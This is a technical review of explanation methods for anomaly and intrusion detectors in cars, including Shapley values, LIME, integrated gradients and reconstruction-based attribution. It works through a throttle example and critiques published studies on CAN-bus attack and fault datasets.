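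In larger networks, smearing can even reach unrelated signals. Shimillas, Malialis and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer-based Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Localization*, trained a transformer, a network that mixes information across time steps and signals, to rebuild two uncorrelated series. When they put anomalies into the first, the network also rebuilt the second incorrectly, even though the second's readings were normal. Inside the network, each series becomes a weighted combination of all the series, and the learned weights need not match the real correlations.

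### Attempts to undo the smearing

Shimillas and colleagues don't rank the series by their own errors. They hide one series at a time, rebuild the data, and record how much the total error changes. If $E$ is the total error with all $d$ series present and $E^{(i)}$ the error with series $i$ hidden, the score of series $i$ is

$$\frac{(E^{(i)} - E)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} |w_{ij}|\,(E^{(j)} - E)^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} (E^{(j)} - E)^2} ,$$

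where $w_{ij}$ is the correlation between series $i$ and $j$. They compared this with OmniAnomaly, an earlier network that ranks series by their contributions to the reconstruction error. In picking out the anomalous series at each moment, OmniAnomaly had F1 scores of 0.52 and 0.56 on two sets of server measurements and 0.41 on synthetic waves. The new score reached 0.92, 0.70 and 0.84.

The gain in this test is hard to transfer to a car for two reasons. The two methods used different networks, so part of the difference may come from better reconstruction. The cut-off for calling a series anomalous used the true number of anomalous series, which is unknown when an alarm goes off. The formula also works poorly for the throttle, because pedal, throttle and engine speed are almost perfectly correlated in normal driving. Every $w_{ij}$ is therefore close to 1, and all three signals get nearly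 the same score. The method is better suited to separating unrelated signals, such as a door switch and a throttle.

*Low Rank Transformer for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2026) describes a method that calculates how much each input contributed to each rebuilt output and uses these weights to divide the output's error among the inputs. With the averaging autoencoder, the rebuilt pedal value of 2.17 consists of 1 from the throttle, 1.17 from the engine speed and nothing from the pedal. The method therefore assigns none of the pedal's error to the pedal itself, whether the valve has stuck or the pedal signal is false.

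A more direct remedy is to avoid reconstructing healthy upstream signals from the signals they control. *A unified model integrating Granger causality-based causal discovery and fault diagnosis* (Lv, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of chemical plants, forecasts each variable only from the variables that drive it. Deviations then appear only in variables with a causal link to the root cause. For the car, such a model would forecast the pedal from its own past, the throttle from the pedal and the engine speed from the throttle. If the pedal has stayed at 0, the expected values are 0, 0 and 3, and the squared errors are 0, 9 and 0.25. The throttle has by far the largest error, which is correct for a stuck valve or a forged command but still wrong if the pedal signal has been falsely at 0 all along.

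Forecast errors also change during a fault. If the model uses the throttle's own recent values, the throttle's forecast error will be large when the throttle jumps from 0 to 3. After a few steps at 3, the model will predict 3 again, so the error fades while the fault persists.

The opposite of smearing happens when a flexible network copies its input too well. An autoencoder that rebuilds the readings exactly, as 0, 3 and 3.5, raises no alarm and leaves no errors by which to rank the signals. *CLOSURE* (2026) notes more generally that a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the signals still have their normal relations to one another.

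### A test on staged faults

*TeVAE* (Correia, Goos and colleagues, 2024) tested such explanations on faults instead of attacks, monitoring an electric drive unit and its battery through 13 signals on a test bench at Mercedes-Benz. Its autoencoder, trained on 512 hours of unlabelled test runs, outputs a mean and standard deviation for each signal, so the anomaly score is a sum of the surprisals described above. When the score first exceeds the threshold, the software names the signal with the largest surprisal as the root cause.

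Engineers staged 47 faulty runs of four types:

- In 16 runs, the bench used the wrong wheel diameter, which affects only the calculated vehicle speed.
- In 8 runs, energy recovery during braking was off, which affects the torques and the battery's charge.
- In 15 runs, a simulator replaced the battery, which changes voltages and currents.
- In 8 runs, the cooling was too weak, which raises the temperatures of the motor and inverter.

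Correia and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the named signal was listed as affected by that fault. A random choice among the 13 signals would count as correct in roughly a fifth of the faulty runs.

The model caught 57% of the faulty runs, and 92% of its alarms were genuine. The share of alarms that were genuine and ranked a correct signal first was 63% in most experiments but 76% in the comparison with other models, although the configuration and all the other figures were the same. Depending on which value is right, the top signal was correct in about 68% or 83% of the genuine detections. Both rates are far better than chance, but the top signal is still wrong often enough to send a mechanic to the wrong place.

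Removing the model's attention component raised the share of alarms explained correctly to 85% but lowered the share of faults caught to 42%. The explanations probably improved because the weaker detector catches mainly obvious faults, which are easier to explain. Comparing explanations across detectors is therefore unfair unless the explanations are for the same alarms.

Reported success also depends on how it is measured. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) introduces a measure that counts a diagnosis as successful when at least one true cause is among the three highest-ranked signals. This is much more lenient than requiring the top-ranked signal to be a true cause. In the throttle example, which has only three signals, every diagnosis would count as successful.

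In the bench test, a signal counted as a correct "root cause" could be only an effect, such as the high temperature in the runs with weak cooling. *Causal Disentanglement Learning for Accurate Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) uses the term just as loosely, for the variables with the highest combined forecast and reconstruction errors.

### Surprisal in packet fields: X-SPUR

Automotive Ethernet carries video, clock signals and CAN messages wrapped in network packets, and much of a packet isn't a physical quantity that an autoencoder could rebuild with a small or large error. A port number, for example, is either the usual one or it isn't. In X-SPUR, Kim and Jeong therefore extend the idea behind X-CANIDS with a language model. Software turns each packet into text containing up to 180 named fields, then cuts the text into tokens, short pieces from a fixed vocabulary of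 16,000. The model reads windows of ten packets and predicts each token from the earlier ones and from the time gaps between packets. It was trained only on normal traffic. It has 98.5 million parameters, which is demanding for a production control unit.

The surprisal of token $x_j$ is

$$CE_j = -\log P(x_j \mid x_{<j}, s_{<j}) ,$$

where $x_{<j}$ stands for the earlier tokens and $s_{<j}$ for the time gaps that accompany them. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69. In the flooding attack, the forged messages used port 60000, which never occurred in normal traffic, and its surprisal of almost 12 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 160,000.

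To explain an alarm, the software averages the surprisals of the tokens in each field $f$:

$$CE_f = \frac{1}{|T_f|} \sum_{j \in T_f} CE_j ,$$

where $T_f$ is the set of tokens belonging to the field. The anomaly score uses the same surprisals differently. It averages only the highest 5%, and separately the highest 3%, so that a few strange tokens don't disappear among hundreds of ordinary ones. It then smooths both averages over 63 neighbouring windows and expresses each as a distance from the normal level for the protocol, in standard deviations. The larger distance decides.

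Because of these extra steps, the list of fields does not always explain the alarm. Smoothing can push an ordinary window over the threshold because its neighbours are unusual, even though its own fields are normal. The score also counts unusually low surprisal as abnormal, so traffic that is too predictable can raise an alarm even when no field stands out.

The order of the fields also matters, because the model reads in one direction. Suppose it reads the throttle example in the order pedal, throttle, engine speed, and assigns them probabilities of 0.3, 0.0001 and 0.2. The surprisals are 1.2, 9.2 and 1.6, so the throttle ranks first. A model that has learned the same distribution of normal driving data but reads the signals in reverse might give the engine speed a probability of 0.1, the throttle 0.3 and the pedal 0.0002. The total surprisal is still 12.0, but the pedal now accounts for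 8.5 of it. Both rankings follow correctly from the same distribution, and which one helps the mechanic depends on which part has failed.

On the public dataset TOW-IDS, X-SPUR had an AUC of 0.9987, against 0.9969 reported for AERO, an earlier detector that needs hand-made features. Kim and Jeong call the difference marginal, and X-SPUR averaged 0.9939, below AERO's figure, over five more training runs with different random seeds. Kim and Jeong also chose the window size and the smoothing width by how they affected the AUC, which requires labelled attacks. The case for X-SPUR therefore rests more on its explanations than on better detection.

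The explanations fit the attacks in the published examples. Replayed CAN messages had valid headers and stood out only in the payload. An attack on the network's clock stood out by its packet length, because normal traffic alternates between 60 and 90 bytes, while the flood of false clock messages contained only 60-byte packets. Floods with random addresses raised the surprisal of nearly every header field. Kim and Jeong don't count how often the attacked field ranked first across all alarms, so these patterns are illustrations, like the six attacks on the Hyundai recording.

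Injected video frames were the hardest attack to detect. X-SPUR missed 15.77% of these windows, compared with 2.43% for AERO, and would have missed 97% without smoothing. The injected frames contain valid video, and only the stream counters and a timestamp show signs of the attack. The timestamp follows a media clock whose values the model predicts poorly even in normal traffic, so its surprisal is always high and a false value barely raises it.

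The same group of fields, led by the same timestamp, also caused most of the false alarms. X-SPUR wrongly flagged 9,646 normal windows, or 0.81%, and 61% of them came from two video streams. Lowering the threshold from 3.91 would catch some of the missed attacks, which typically scored 3.4. But about twice as many normal video windows have scores in that range, so each additional attack window caught would add about two false alarms. Kim and Jeong could trace both kinds of error to one source because they had the list of fields, not just a single score per window.

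X-SPUR adjusts for the usual surprisal of each protocol but not of each field. It could compare each field's surprisal with that field's normal level, much as X-CANIDS divides by each signal's own limit. This would move the timestamp down the list in false alarms, but it would not expose the injected frames, because the attack only replaces one unpredictable timestamp with another.

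## Shapley values, local approximations and gradients

Splitting a score into its terms works only for detectors that add up one term per signal. A classifier that outputs the probability of "spoofing" has no such terms. Feature attribution methods can handle both kinds of detector, because they change the inputs and record how the output changes. To remove an input, they must replace it with another value, since a car always has some throttle reading. These replacement values form the baseline.

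Take a detector that compares the throttle with the pedal and the engine speed with the throttle:

$$s = (\text{throttle} - \text{pedal})^2 + (\text{engine speed} - \text{throttle})^2 .$$

With pedal = 0, throttle = 3 and engine speed = 3.5, the score is 9 + 0.25 = 9.25. An engineer can see from this formula that the relation between pedal and throttle caused the alarm, and needs no further explanation. The engineer can't read such relations from a neural network, so an attribution method has to divide the 9.25 among individual signals and decide how to split the 9 between pedal and throttle.

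### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. For an alarm, the players are the signals and the winnings are the anomaly score. Let $v(S)$ be the score when the signals in the set $S$ keep their readings and all the others take baseline values. With $d$ signals, which form the set $N$, the Shapley value of signal $i$ is

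$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr] .$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the score when signal $i$ gets its real reading back. *Research on Fault Diagnosis of Mechanical Bearings Based on Transfer Learning* describes the sum as a feature's average marginal effect over all subsets of the other features. The fraction is each subset's weight in this average. It is the probability that exactly the signals in $S$ come before $i$ if the signals get their readings back one at a time in random order.

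The throttle example has three signals, so there are eight subsets. The table gives the score for each subset under two ways of filling in the missing signals.

| Signals that keep their readings | Score if the others are 0 | Score if the others take the values that make it smallest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Pedal | 0 | 0 |
| Throttle | 18 | 0 |
| Engine speed | 12.25 | 0 |
| Pedal, throttle | 18 | 9 |
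| Pedal, engine speed | 12.25 | 6.125 |
| Throttle, engine speed | 9.25 | 0.25 |
| All three | 9.25 | 9.25 |

With the other features at 0, the throttle's effect depends on whether the engine speed has already been restored. In the three orders where the throttle comes before the engine speed, it raises the score by 18. In the other three it lowers the score by 3, from 12.25 to 9.25, because an engine speed of 3.5 fits an open throttle better than a closed one. The throttle's Shapley value is the average over the six orders, (3 × 18 − 3 × 3)/6 = 7.5. The engine speed's value is 1.75 and the pedal's is 0.

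The pedal's attribution is zero because its reading equals the baseline, so replacing the baseline with the actual reading never changes the score. But the pedal's reading of 0 is half of the mismatch that set off the alarm. With a zero baseline, the method can't attribute any of the score to a signal that is suspicious because it stayed at 0.

The value of 18 for the throttle alone is also odd, since it is almost twice the alarm's score. It is the score of a car whose throttle is at 3 while the engine speed is still at 0, a combination that neither a healthy car nor this faulty one produces, except briefly after the valve opens. A written formula gives a predictable score for such an input, but a neural network trained only on normal driving could output almost anything.

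### How the filling changes the ranking

One way to avoid impossible combinations is to give the missing signals the values that minimize the score while the other signals stay fixed. If only the throttle stays, the pedal and the engine speed both become 3 and the score is 0. If the pedal and the engine speed stay, the best throttle value is halfway between them, at 1.75, and the score is 6.125. The Shapley values are then 5.52 for the pedal, 2.58 for the throttle and 1.15 for the engine speed. They also add up to 9.25, but the pedal now has the largest value.

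A third option is to compare the alarm with normal driving with the pedal pressed to 3, when all three signals are at 3. This state is as normal as idling, since both score 0.

| Filling for the missing signals | Pedal | Throttle | Engine speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, foot off the pedal | 0 | 7.50 | 1.75 |
| 3, driver pressing the pedal | 9.00 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Values that make the score smallest | 5.52 | 2.58 | 1.15 |

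The first row attributes the increase in the score, compared with having the foot off the pedal, to the open throttle. The second row attributes the increase, compared with a driver asking for this much throttle, to the pedal. Both are correct about the detector. A mechanic would want the first row for a stuck valve and the second for a false pedal signal.

Shapley values have some mathematical guarantees, and *Explainability and Transparency of Classifiers for Air-Handling Unit Faults* lists three for SHAP. The values add up to the model's output, a feature that is missing from the input gets 0, and a feature's value can't decrease when a change to the model increases that feature's effect. These guarantees take $v(S)$ as given, so they hold for all three rows and don't settle the choice between them.

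In practice, engineers often average over a sample of normal data as the baseline, so the attributions depend on the make-up of the sample. If it contains only idling states at 0 and driving states at 3, the pedal's average share is 9 times the proportion of driving states, and the throttle's is 7.5 times the proportion of idling states. The pedal's share is therefore larger once driving states exceed about 45% of the sample. Engineers could attribute the same alarm to different signals depending on whether the sample came from city traffic or a motorway.

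Some researchers instead compute Shapley values along a causal graph, which requires knowing which signals drive which.

### KernelSHAP

The exact formula needs the score of every subset, because a signal's effect can be different in each of them. Three signals have 8 subsets, but the 107 signals in X-CANIDS have $2^{107}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{32}$. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP (2017) estimates the values from a sample of subsets instead. It replaces the missing signals with values from background data, records the scores, and fits a linear formula to them:

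$$v(S) \approx \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i .$$

Each subset counts in the fit with the weight

$$w(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)} .$$

This weight is largest for subsets with few signals or nearly all of them, which show most clearly the effect of one signal alone or of its removal. The weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, so the fit must match their scores exactly. Fitting all subsets with these weights gives the exact Shapley values, while fitting a sample of subsets gives an approximation that varies from run to run.

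KernelSHAP treats the detector as a black box, but with 2,000 subsets and 100 background states, it has to run the detector 200,000 times to explain one alarm. It also picks background values without regard to the readings it keeps, so the throttle reading of 3 may end up next to a pedal reading from a parked car.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, also fits a linear formula, but only near one input. *The Evolving Security of the Internet of Vehicles*, a survey, describes it as a sparse linear model that LIME fits to perturbed samples. The software makes many altered copies $z_k$ of the input $x$, runs the detector $f$ on each one, and looks for the coefficients that minimise

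$$\sum_k \pi_x(z_k)\,\Bigl(f(z_k) - w_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i z_{k,i}\Bigr)^2 + \Omega(w) .$$

The weight $\pi_x(z_k)$ shrinks as a copy gets further from the original, and $\Omega(w)$ penalises formulas that use many signals.

For the throttle alarm, small random changes in all three readings, equally likely in both directions, give coefficients of −6 for the pedal, 5 for the throttle and 1 for the engine speed. Pressing the pedal slightly would lower the score the most, and closing the throttle slightly would lower it almost as much. The coefficients are slopes, not shares of the score, and they don't add up to 9.25.

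LIME can also switch signals on and off, as KernelSHAP does, and then it needs a baseline too. With a baseline of 0 and equal weights for all eight subsets, the coefficients are again 0, 7.5 and 1.75. But if nearly all the weight goes to the copies with at most one signal switched off, the coefficient is −3 for the throttle and −8.75 for the engine speed. Switching off either one alone raises the score, so both appear to make the car look more normal. The user sets the range within which LIME counts a copy as near, and here that setting reverses the signs.

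### Integrated gradients

If the detector is a neural network and its internals are accessible, software can compute gradients, which measure how fast the score changes with each input. A gradient at the alarm itself describes only tiny changes. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, therefore add up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

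$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In practice, the software averages the gradients at a few dozen points on the line. The results add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score.

The line for the throttle example from a baseline of 0 passes through states such as pedal = 0, throttle = 1.5 and engine speed = 1.75. The gradient for the throttle is $5\alpha$ at each point. Its integral is 2.5, which multiplied by the distance of 3 gives 7.5. The engine speed gets 1.75 and the pedal 0. From a baseline of 3 for every signal, the pedal gets 9, the throttle 0 and the engine speed 0.25. These numbers equal the Shapley values because this score contains only squares and products of two signals. For most networks the two methods give different results, and researchers have measured how much the results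 of such methods differ for the same CAN detector.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, a review of work on components such as bearings, warns that these gradient-based explanations depend on the baseline. It recommends testing an explanation by deleting the highest-ranked inputs and measuring how much the output changes. Deleting an input means replacing its value, so the test needs a baseline too. If the replacement is 0, deleting the throttle raises the alarm's score from 9.25 to 12.25, and deleting the pedal does not change it. If the replacement is the best-fitting value, deleting the pedal lowers the score to 0.25. An attribution can therefore pass the test simply because the test uses the same baseline.

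### Comparing an alarm with similar normal states

For an anomaly detector, a sensible baseline is a normal state that resembles the alarm in every signal except the one under examination. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, look for such states in recordings of normal operation. For each sensor $j$, their method leaves out that sensor, finds the three normal windows closest to the alarm in the remaining sensors, and inserts those windows' values for sensor $j$. The attribution is the average drop in the anomaly score:

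$$\hat\phi_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl[f(W) - f\bigl(W^{(-j)}, W'_{k,j}\bigr)\Bigr] .$$

Here $W$ is the alarm window, $W^{(-j)}$ is the same window without sensor $j$, and $W'_{k,j}$ is that sensor's values in the $k$-th of the $K$ similar windows. With many sensors, distances between raw readings are unreliable, so Mishra and colleagues compress the windows first. One version uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which reduces each window to eight numbers, and the other uses UMAP, which tries to keep similar windows close together.

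They tested it on SWaT, recordings of a small water treatment plant under attack, with 51 sensors and actuators, and on measurements of ten variables from a system of servers. They measured the share of the truly responsible variables that appeared among the top three.

| Method | Water plant | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.059 | 0.300 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.311 |
| ShaTS, a Shapley method for time series | 0.393 | 0.915 |
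| Conditional attribution with VAE | 0.537 | 0.948 |
| Conditional attribution with UMAP | 0.481 | 0.956 |

The first row, which follows from the number of variables, shows that KernelSHAP was no better than guessing in either test. The water-plant results are more informative than the server results, which look strong but come from picking three of only ten variables. For 17 of the 36 water-plant attacks, the VAE version had every responsible sensor in its top three. It had some of them there for five attacks and none for 14.

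The comparison with KernelSHAP and ShaTS is fair in that all three methods explained the same detector. Mishra and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other detectors, and the VAE version beat both other methods every time. Window length mattered more. The VAE version's result fell from 0.537 with windows of 50 time steps to 0.287 with windows of 500. The VAE version takes about 22 seconds per window on the water-plant data, against 19 for KernelSHAP, which is acceptable in a workshop but far too slow while driving.

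Mishra and colleagues call the difference between their attribution and one with unconditional replacement values a bias of the latter. This assumes that the conditional attribution is right, which may not be true in the throttle example. Suppose that the three signals are always equal in normal driving, and that the method takes replacement values from the single closest normal state. Given throttle = 3 and engine speed = 3.5, it replaces the pedal reading with 3.25, which lowers the score by 8.94. Replacing the throttle lowers the score by 3.13, and replacing the engine speed with 1.5, halfway between the other two, raises it by 2. The method therefore ranks the pedal first even if the valve has stuck. Realistic replacements avoid impossible inputs, but they still tend to attribute the anomaly to the signal that disagrees with the majority.

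### The smallest change that looks normal

An earlier method for vehicles didn't need a fixed baseline at all. Wickramasinghe, Marino and colleagues (2022), in *RX-ADS*, borrowed a technique from attacks on machine learning, in which an attacker makes the smallest change to an input that alters the model's output. They used it on alarms from an autoencoder, to find the normal-looking input $x''$ that is closest to the anomalous one $x'$:

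$$\min_{x''} \lVert x' - x'' \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(x'') \le \tau,\quad x_{\min} \le x'' \le x_{\max} .$$

$J$ is the reconstruction error, $\tau$ is the alarm threshold, and the limits come from the training data. The explanation is the difference between the two inputs. With a threshold of 1, the smallest change for the throttle alarm raises the pedal by 1.42 and lowers the throttle by 0.69 and the engine speed by 0.73. The pedal again changes most, for the same reason as in the averaging autoencoder.

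The inputs to RX-ADS were counts and timings of messages in a window, such as the number of different IDs. On recordings from a Hyundai, its accuracy was 99.47% for floods of high-priority messages and 99.19% for random messages. The explanations distinguished the two attacks, linking floods to many messages with ID 0000 and random messages to an unusual number of different IDs.

The explanations also listed longer average gaps between messages during both attacks. Wickramasinghe and colleagues attribute this to collisions and to the attack paralysing some of the car's functions. But they had already found large gaps in the attack recordings, which they trimmed before the experiment. Windows between the injected messages also looked abnormal, although they contained no forged messages, so the team raised the threshold to count them as normal. The longer gaps may therefore be partly a result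 of how the recordings were made, not of what a flood does to a bus.

### Attributions for attacks on the CAN bus

SHAP is now commonly added to intrusion detectors, but its output can only be as specific as the detector's inputs. In *CANGuard*, Sajib, Mia and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to sort CAN messages into normal traffic, floods and four kinds of spoofing (accelerator, engine speed, vehicle speed and steering wheel). Its accuracy was 99.89%. The average SHAP values over many messages were highest for payload bytes 4 and 5, counting from 0.

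Sajib and colleagues link this to the spoofing attacks, which change particular bytes. However, they had removed the message ID from the inputs. Byte 4 may hold part of a speed in one message and a counter in another, and the average is taken across all messages. The result therefore identifies only positions in a payload, and a mechanic could not derive a signal from it. They also don't state which data they used as the SHAP background. The software deleted duplicate rows before grouping messages into sequences, so neighbours in a sequence may not have followed each other on the bus.

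A similar problem can arise with LIME. Patel, Jhaveri and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Cybersecurity in Internet of Vehicles*, use it to explain random forests and boosted trees that detect the same kinds of attack. Their data preparation includes principal component analysis, so a LIME coefficient may apply to a mixture of inputs, and someone would then have to translate it back into readings from the car.

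Decoded signals make the results easier to understand. In *Modelos Interpretáveis com Inteligência Artificial Explicável (XAI) na Detecção de Intrusões*, Dresch, Scherer and colleagues (2024) trained boosted trees on the X-CANIDS recordings and used an open CAN database and Hyundai's repair manuals to work out what the signals meant.

For random messages, the signals with the highest SHAP values included the error status of the seat-occupant sensor, a CO2 warning, temperatures from the climate control and the odometer. For fabrication attacks, they were the steering angle, its rate of change, the steering sensor's status, the odometer and the estimated remaining range. Dresch and colleagues conclude that the random-message attack was aimed mainly at the climate control, but this doesn't follow, because they describe such an attack as using random IDs and contents. More likely, a random value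 in a CO2 warning or an error status stands out because these signals hardly ever change, like the odometer in the X-CANIDS fuzzing test. SHAP shows which signals helped the classifier recognise the attack, and the attacker may not have been targeting any of them.

The odometer and the remaining range may be shortcuts, because both change slowly and can reveal which drive a row of data came from. In the fabrication data, high odometer readings counted towards "normal", as they would if some of the normal rows came from a later drive. Dresch and colleagues don't test this. They also read the plots inconsistently. In one passage, high values of the steering sensor's status count only towards "normal", and in another they count towards an attack.

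### Attributions for injected faults

In *An explainable hybrid deep learning-enabled intelligent fault detection and diagnosis approach* (Abboush, Ghannoum and Rausch, 2026), a group at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany applied attribution to faults on a test bench. The bench runs a simulated car with a gasoline engine, connected over a CAN bus to real control hardware. The group disturbed the signals of the accelerator pedal, steering angle and engine speed sensors, one or two at a time. A neural network correctly identified the affected sensors in 97.4% of cases.

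The researchers explained the detector with four methods, each with four baselines: zero, the mean, the median and random values. The methods were integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, which compares the activations inside the network with those for a reference input, and two variants that average over several baselines to approximate Shapley values. The zero baseline tended to exaggerate the importance of inputs, and random baselines made the importance scores vary widely. The meaning of zero depends on how engineers scale the data. After standardisation, zero is each signal's average, but if the scale runs from the lowest to the highest reading, an all-zero baseline represents a car with every signal at its minimum at once.

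Across the methods, engine power ranked first, followed by the flow through a fuel pressure valve and the air-fuel ratio. The throttle position came ninth. The three disturbed sensors, which measure pedal position, steering angle and engine speed, could not appear in the ranking because they are not among the network's 24 inputs. The network found the faults by their effects on the rest of the car. The attributions describe those effects, so an engineer who checked the highest-ranked signal for the fault would never find it there.

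As a check, Abboush and colleagues trained the network again on only the ten highest-ranked inputs. Accuracy fell to 95.6%, and training took less than a quarter of the time. This shows that the ten inputs carry most of the information, but not that the ranking was right. Many of the engine's signals move together, so ten randomly chosen inputs might have done almost as well, and they report no such comparison.

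On a test bench, the same drive can be repeated without the fault, which gives a baseline that no car on the road has. Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch (2026), in *Fault Detection and Explainable Classification in Automotive HIL Validation via Denoising Autoencoders*, compare each abnormal window with the same moment of the healthy run. They give the deviations as text to a language model, which returns a fault class, a location and a short reason.

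In one test, the fault was in the accelerator pedal signal, but the throttle signal deviated more from the healthy run, so ranking the signals by deviation would have put the throttle first even with this nearly ideal baseline. The language model correctly named the pedal. For every candidate fault, its prompt separates the signal where the fault would be directly visible from the signals it would affect later. The correct answer thus relied on knowledge about the car that the researchers had put in the prompt and that the deviations don't contain.

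The most suitable model, with 24 billion parameters, classified every test window correctly in city and motorway driving but only 71% in the third scenario, which had the most fault types. Most errors there were confusions between accelerator, brake, throttle and steering faults. The prompts included solved examples from earlier seconds of the same runs as the test windows, so the figures don't show how the model would do on a new drive. Without examples, none of the five smaller models tested got more than 53% right.

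In *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (2026), the same three researchers trained smaller language models to locate six classes of injected faults and give written reasons. The best model reached 81.6% on locating faults, but a model can give the correct location with a wrong reason. The written reasons also don't explain the alarms. An automatic check raises an alarm when a safety requirement is violated, for instance when the engine speed stays more than 10% above the demanded value for over half a second. The language model separately diagnoses what may have caused the violation.

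## What explanations revealed about detectors of attacks on the CAN bus

Most studies of vehicle detectors use a single explanation method, so a reader can't tell whether another method would have ranked different inputs first. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Tian and Wang compared five methods on the same CAN detectors. The detectors were a classifier trained on each of two public datasets and an autoencoder trained on one of them. Tian and Wang then retrained the classifiers to stop them from relying on misleading inputs.

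### Detectors with readable inputs

Many neural detectors take in raw messages and learn timing patterns internally, where an explanation can't put a name to them. Tian and Wang computed such patterns in advance and gave them to the network as separate inputs. Besides a message's ID and payload bytes, the network receives these statistics about recent traffic:

- the number of recent messages with the same ID
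- the average time between them, and how much it varies
- the Hamming distance, which is the number of bits that differ between consecutive payloads with the same ID
- the payload entropy, which measures how varied the payload bytes are and is 0 when they are all the same
- the message count, timing and variety of IDs on the whole bus

The software calculates each statistic over several windows, the shortest about 2 milliseconds long. The classifier itself is small, with three hidden layers.

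The first dataset, *CAN-MIRGU*, comes from Rajapaksha, Madzudzo and colleagues (2024), who attacked a moving car. The network sorts the dataset's messages into normal traffic, flooding, fuzzing, spoofing and replay, with an F1 score of 0.91 for fuzzing and at least 0.98 for the other attacks.

The second dataset, *can-train-and-test* (2023), groups the test recordings by whether the car and the attack also occur in the training data. On this dataset, the network only distinguishes attacks from normal traffic.

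| Test recordings | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Known car, known attacks | 99.91% | 0.72 |
| Known car, new attacks | 99.85% | 0.28 |
| Unseen car, known attacks | 98.09% | 0 |
| Unseen car, new attacks | 99.83% | 0 |

The network labelled every message from the unseen cars as normal, and its accuracy stayed high only because attack messages are rare. The score of 0.72 appears to be an average over separate files for each attack, since the F1 score for all messages of that test pooled together is 0.95. The network therefore detects the attacks with many messages well and some of the others badly. Tian and Wang could not reproduce the very good results that the dataset's creators report with a similar network, so part of the weakness may come from how Tian and Wang trained theirs.

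### Shortcuts in the recordings

On CAN-MIRGU, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all ranked payload entropy over the last 2 milliseconds first for flooding, ahead of the message counts, even though a flood is many messages in a short time, whatever they contain. Every flooding message in this dataset contains eight bytes of value 255, but the rate varies, with one flood sending a message every millisecond and another every 20 milliseconds. The payload was therefore a more reliable sign of flooding than the rate, but only in these recordings, and an attacker could remove that sign by sending random bytes.

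The result for fuzzing is stranger, because the network learned that low entropy indicates this attack. Fuzzing normally uses random payloads, which should raise the entropy, as Sharmin, Mansor and colleagues (2024) note in *Benchmarking Frameworks and Comparative Studies of Controller Area Network (CAN) Intrusion Detection*. The CAN-MIRGU attack uses random IDs, but its payloads are identical and consist mostly of bytes with the value 255. The network made little use of the random IDs because the statistic for the variety of IDs changes too slowly to separate a forged message from the genuine messages around it. Tian and Wang suggest a simple alert for unknown IDs instead.

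The throttle detector could learn a similar shortcut. If every forged command in the training recordings opened the throttle to exactly 3, the detector could learn to flag any 3 and ignore the pedal. It would then correctly flag the example but miss a forged command of 4.

Tian and Wang also fitted a TRUSTEE tree to the CAN-MIRGU classifier. The tree tests the last payload byte first. In this dataset, only flooding and fuzzing messages end in 255, and the last byte of every other message is at most 248. The tree classifies messages with a high last byte as fuzzing if the IDs on the bus are varied and as flooding otherwise. For the remaining messages, it treats irregular timing as a sign of spoofing or replay and uses other payload bytes to tell the two apart.

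The tree matched the network in 97.6% of cases. As with Fu's tree, this figure is hard to interpret because attacks are so rare that always answering "normal" would match the network on about 98.5% of the test messages. The thesis doesn't give the mix of normal and attack messages in the data used to measure fidelity. As Tian and Wang point out, a tree fitted to a nearly perfect classifier describes the dataset as much as the network. This is useful for finding flaws in a dataset, because the tree shows that a handful of thresholds can separate the attacks.

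A network can have good reason to rely on payload bytes. If a spoofing attack forges the engine speed, for example, the network should use the bytes that carry it. But the network is taking a shortcut if it only recognises one fixed value that the attack script repeated. A ranking of bytes can't distinguish these two cases, so it is unclear which one explains the two payload bytes that ranked highest for Sajib and colleagues. According to Tian and Wang, the dataset Sajib and colleagues used has no timestamps, so the detector could not have learned the real time between messages, and the ranking can't show whether it would have relied more on timing than on those bytes.

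### Checking an explanation against changed attacks

Explanations of a neural network cannot be checked against known correct ones. But an explanation implies how the detector should behave when an attack changes, and the second dataset can be used to test this because it contains several attacks that differ in only one or two respects.

The clearest case is a pair of spoofing attacks on the same ID. In both, the intruder sends each forged message right after a genuine one. The ID is infrequent, so the message count in a short window rises only from 1 to 2. Other attacks in the training data raise the count much further, and the network doesn't treat a doubling as suspicious. SHAP and LIME indicate that it relies on payload entropy for these attacks. The network perfectly detects the attack whose payload is almost all zeros, which changes the entropy sharply, but completely misses the one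 that imitates legitimate payloads. Since both attacks have the same target and timing, this contrast is good evidence that the explanation is right.

Flooding gave a similar result. All floods in the training data have payloads of zeros, but SHAP and LIME ranked message counts in very short windows first, above payload entropy. The network also caught most floods with other payloads when they came from the known car. Tian and Wang suggest that this result comes from the training data, where most attacks have high message counts but only floods have constant payloads.

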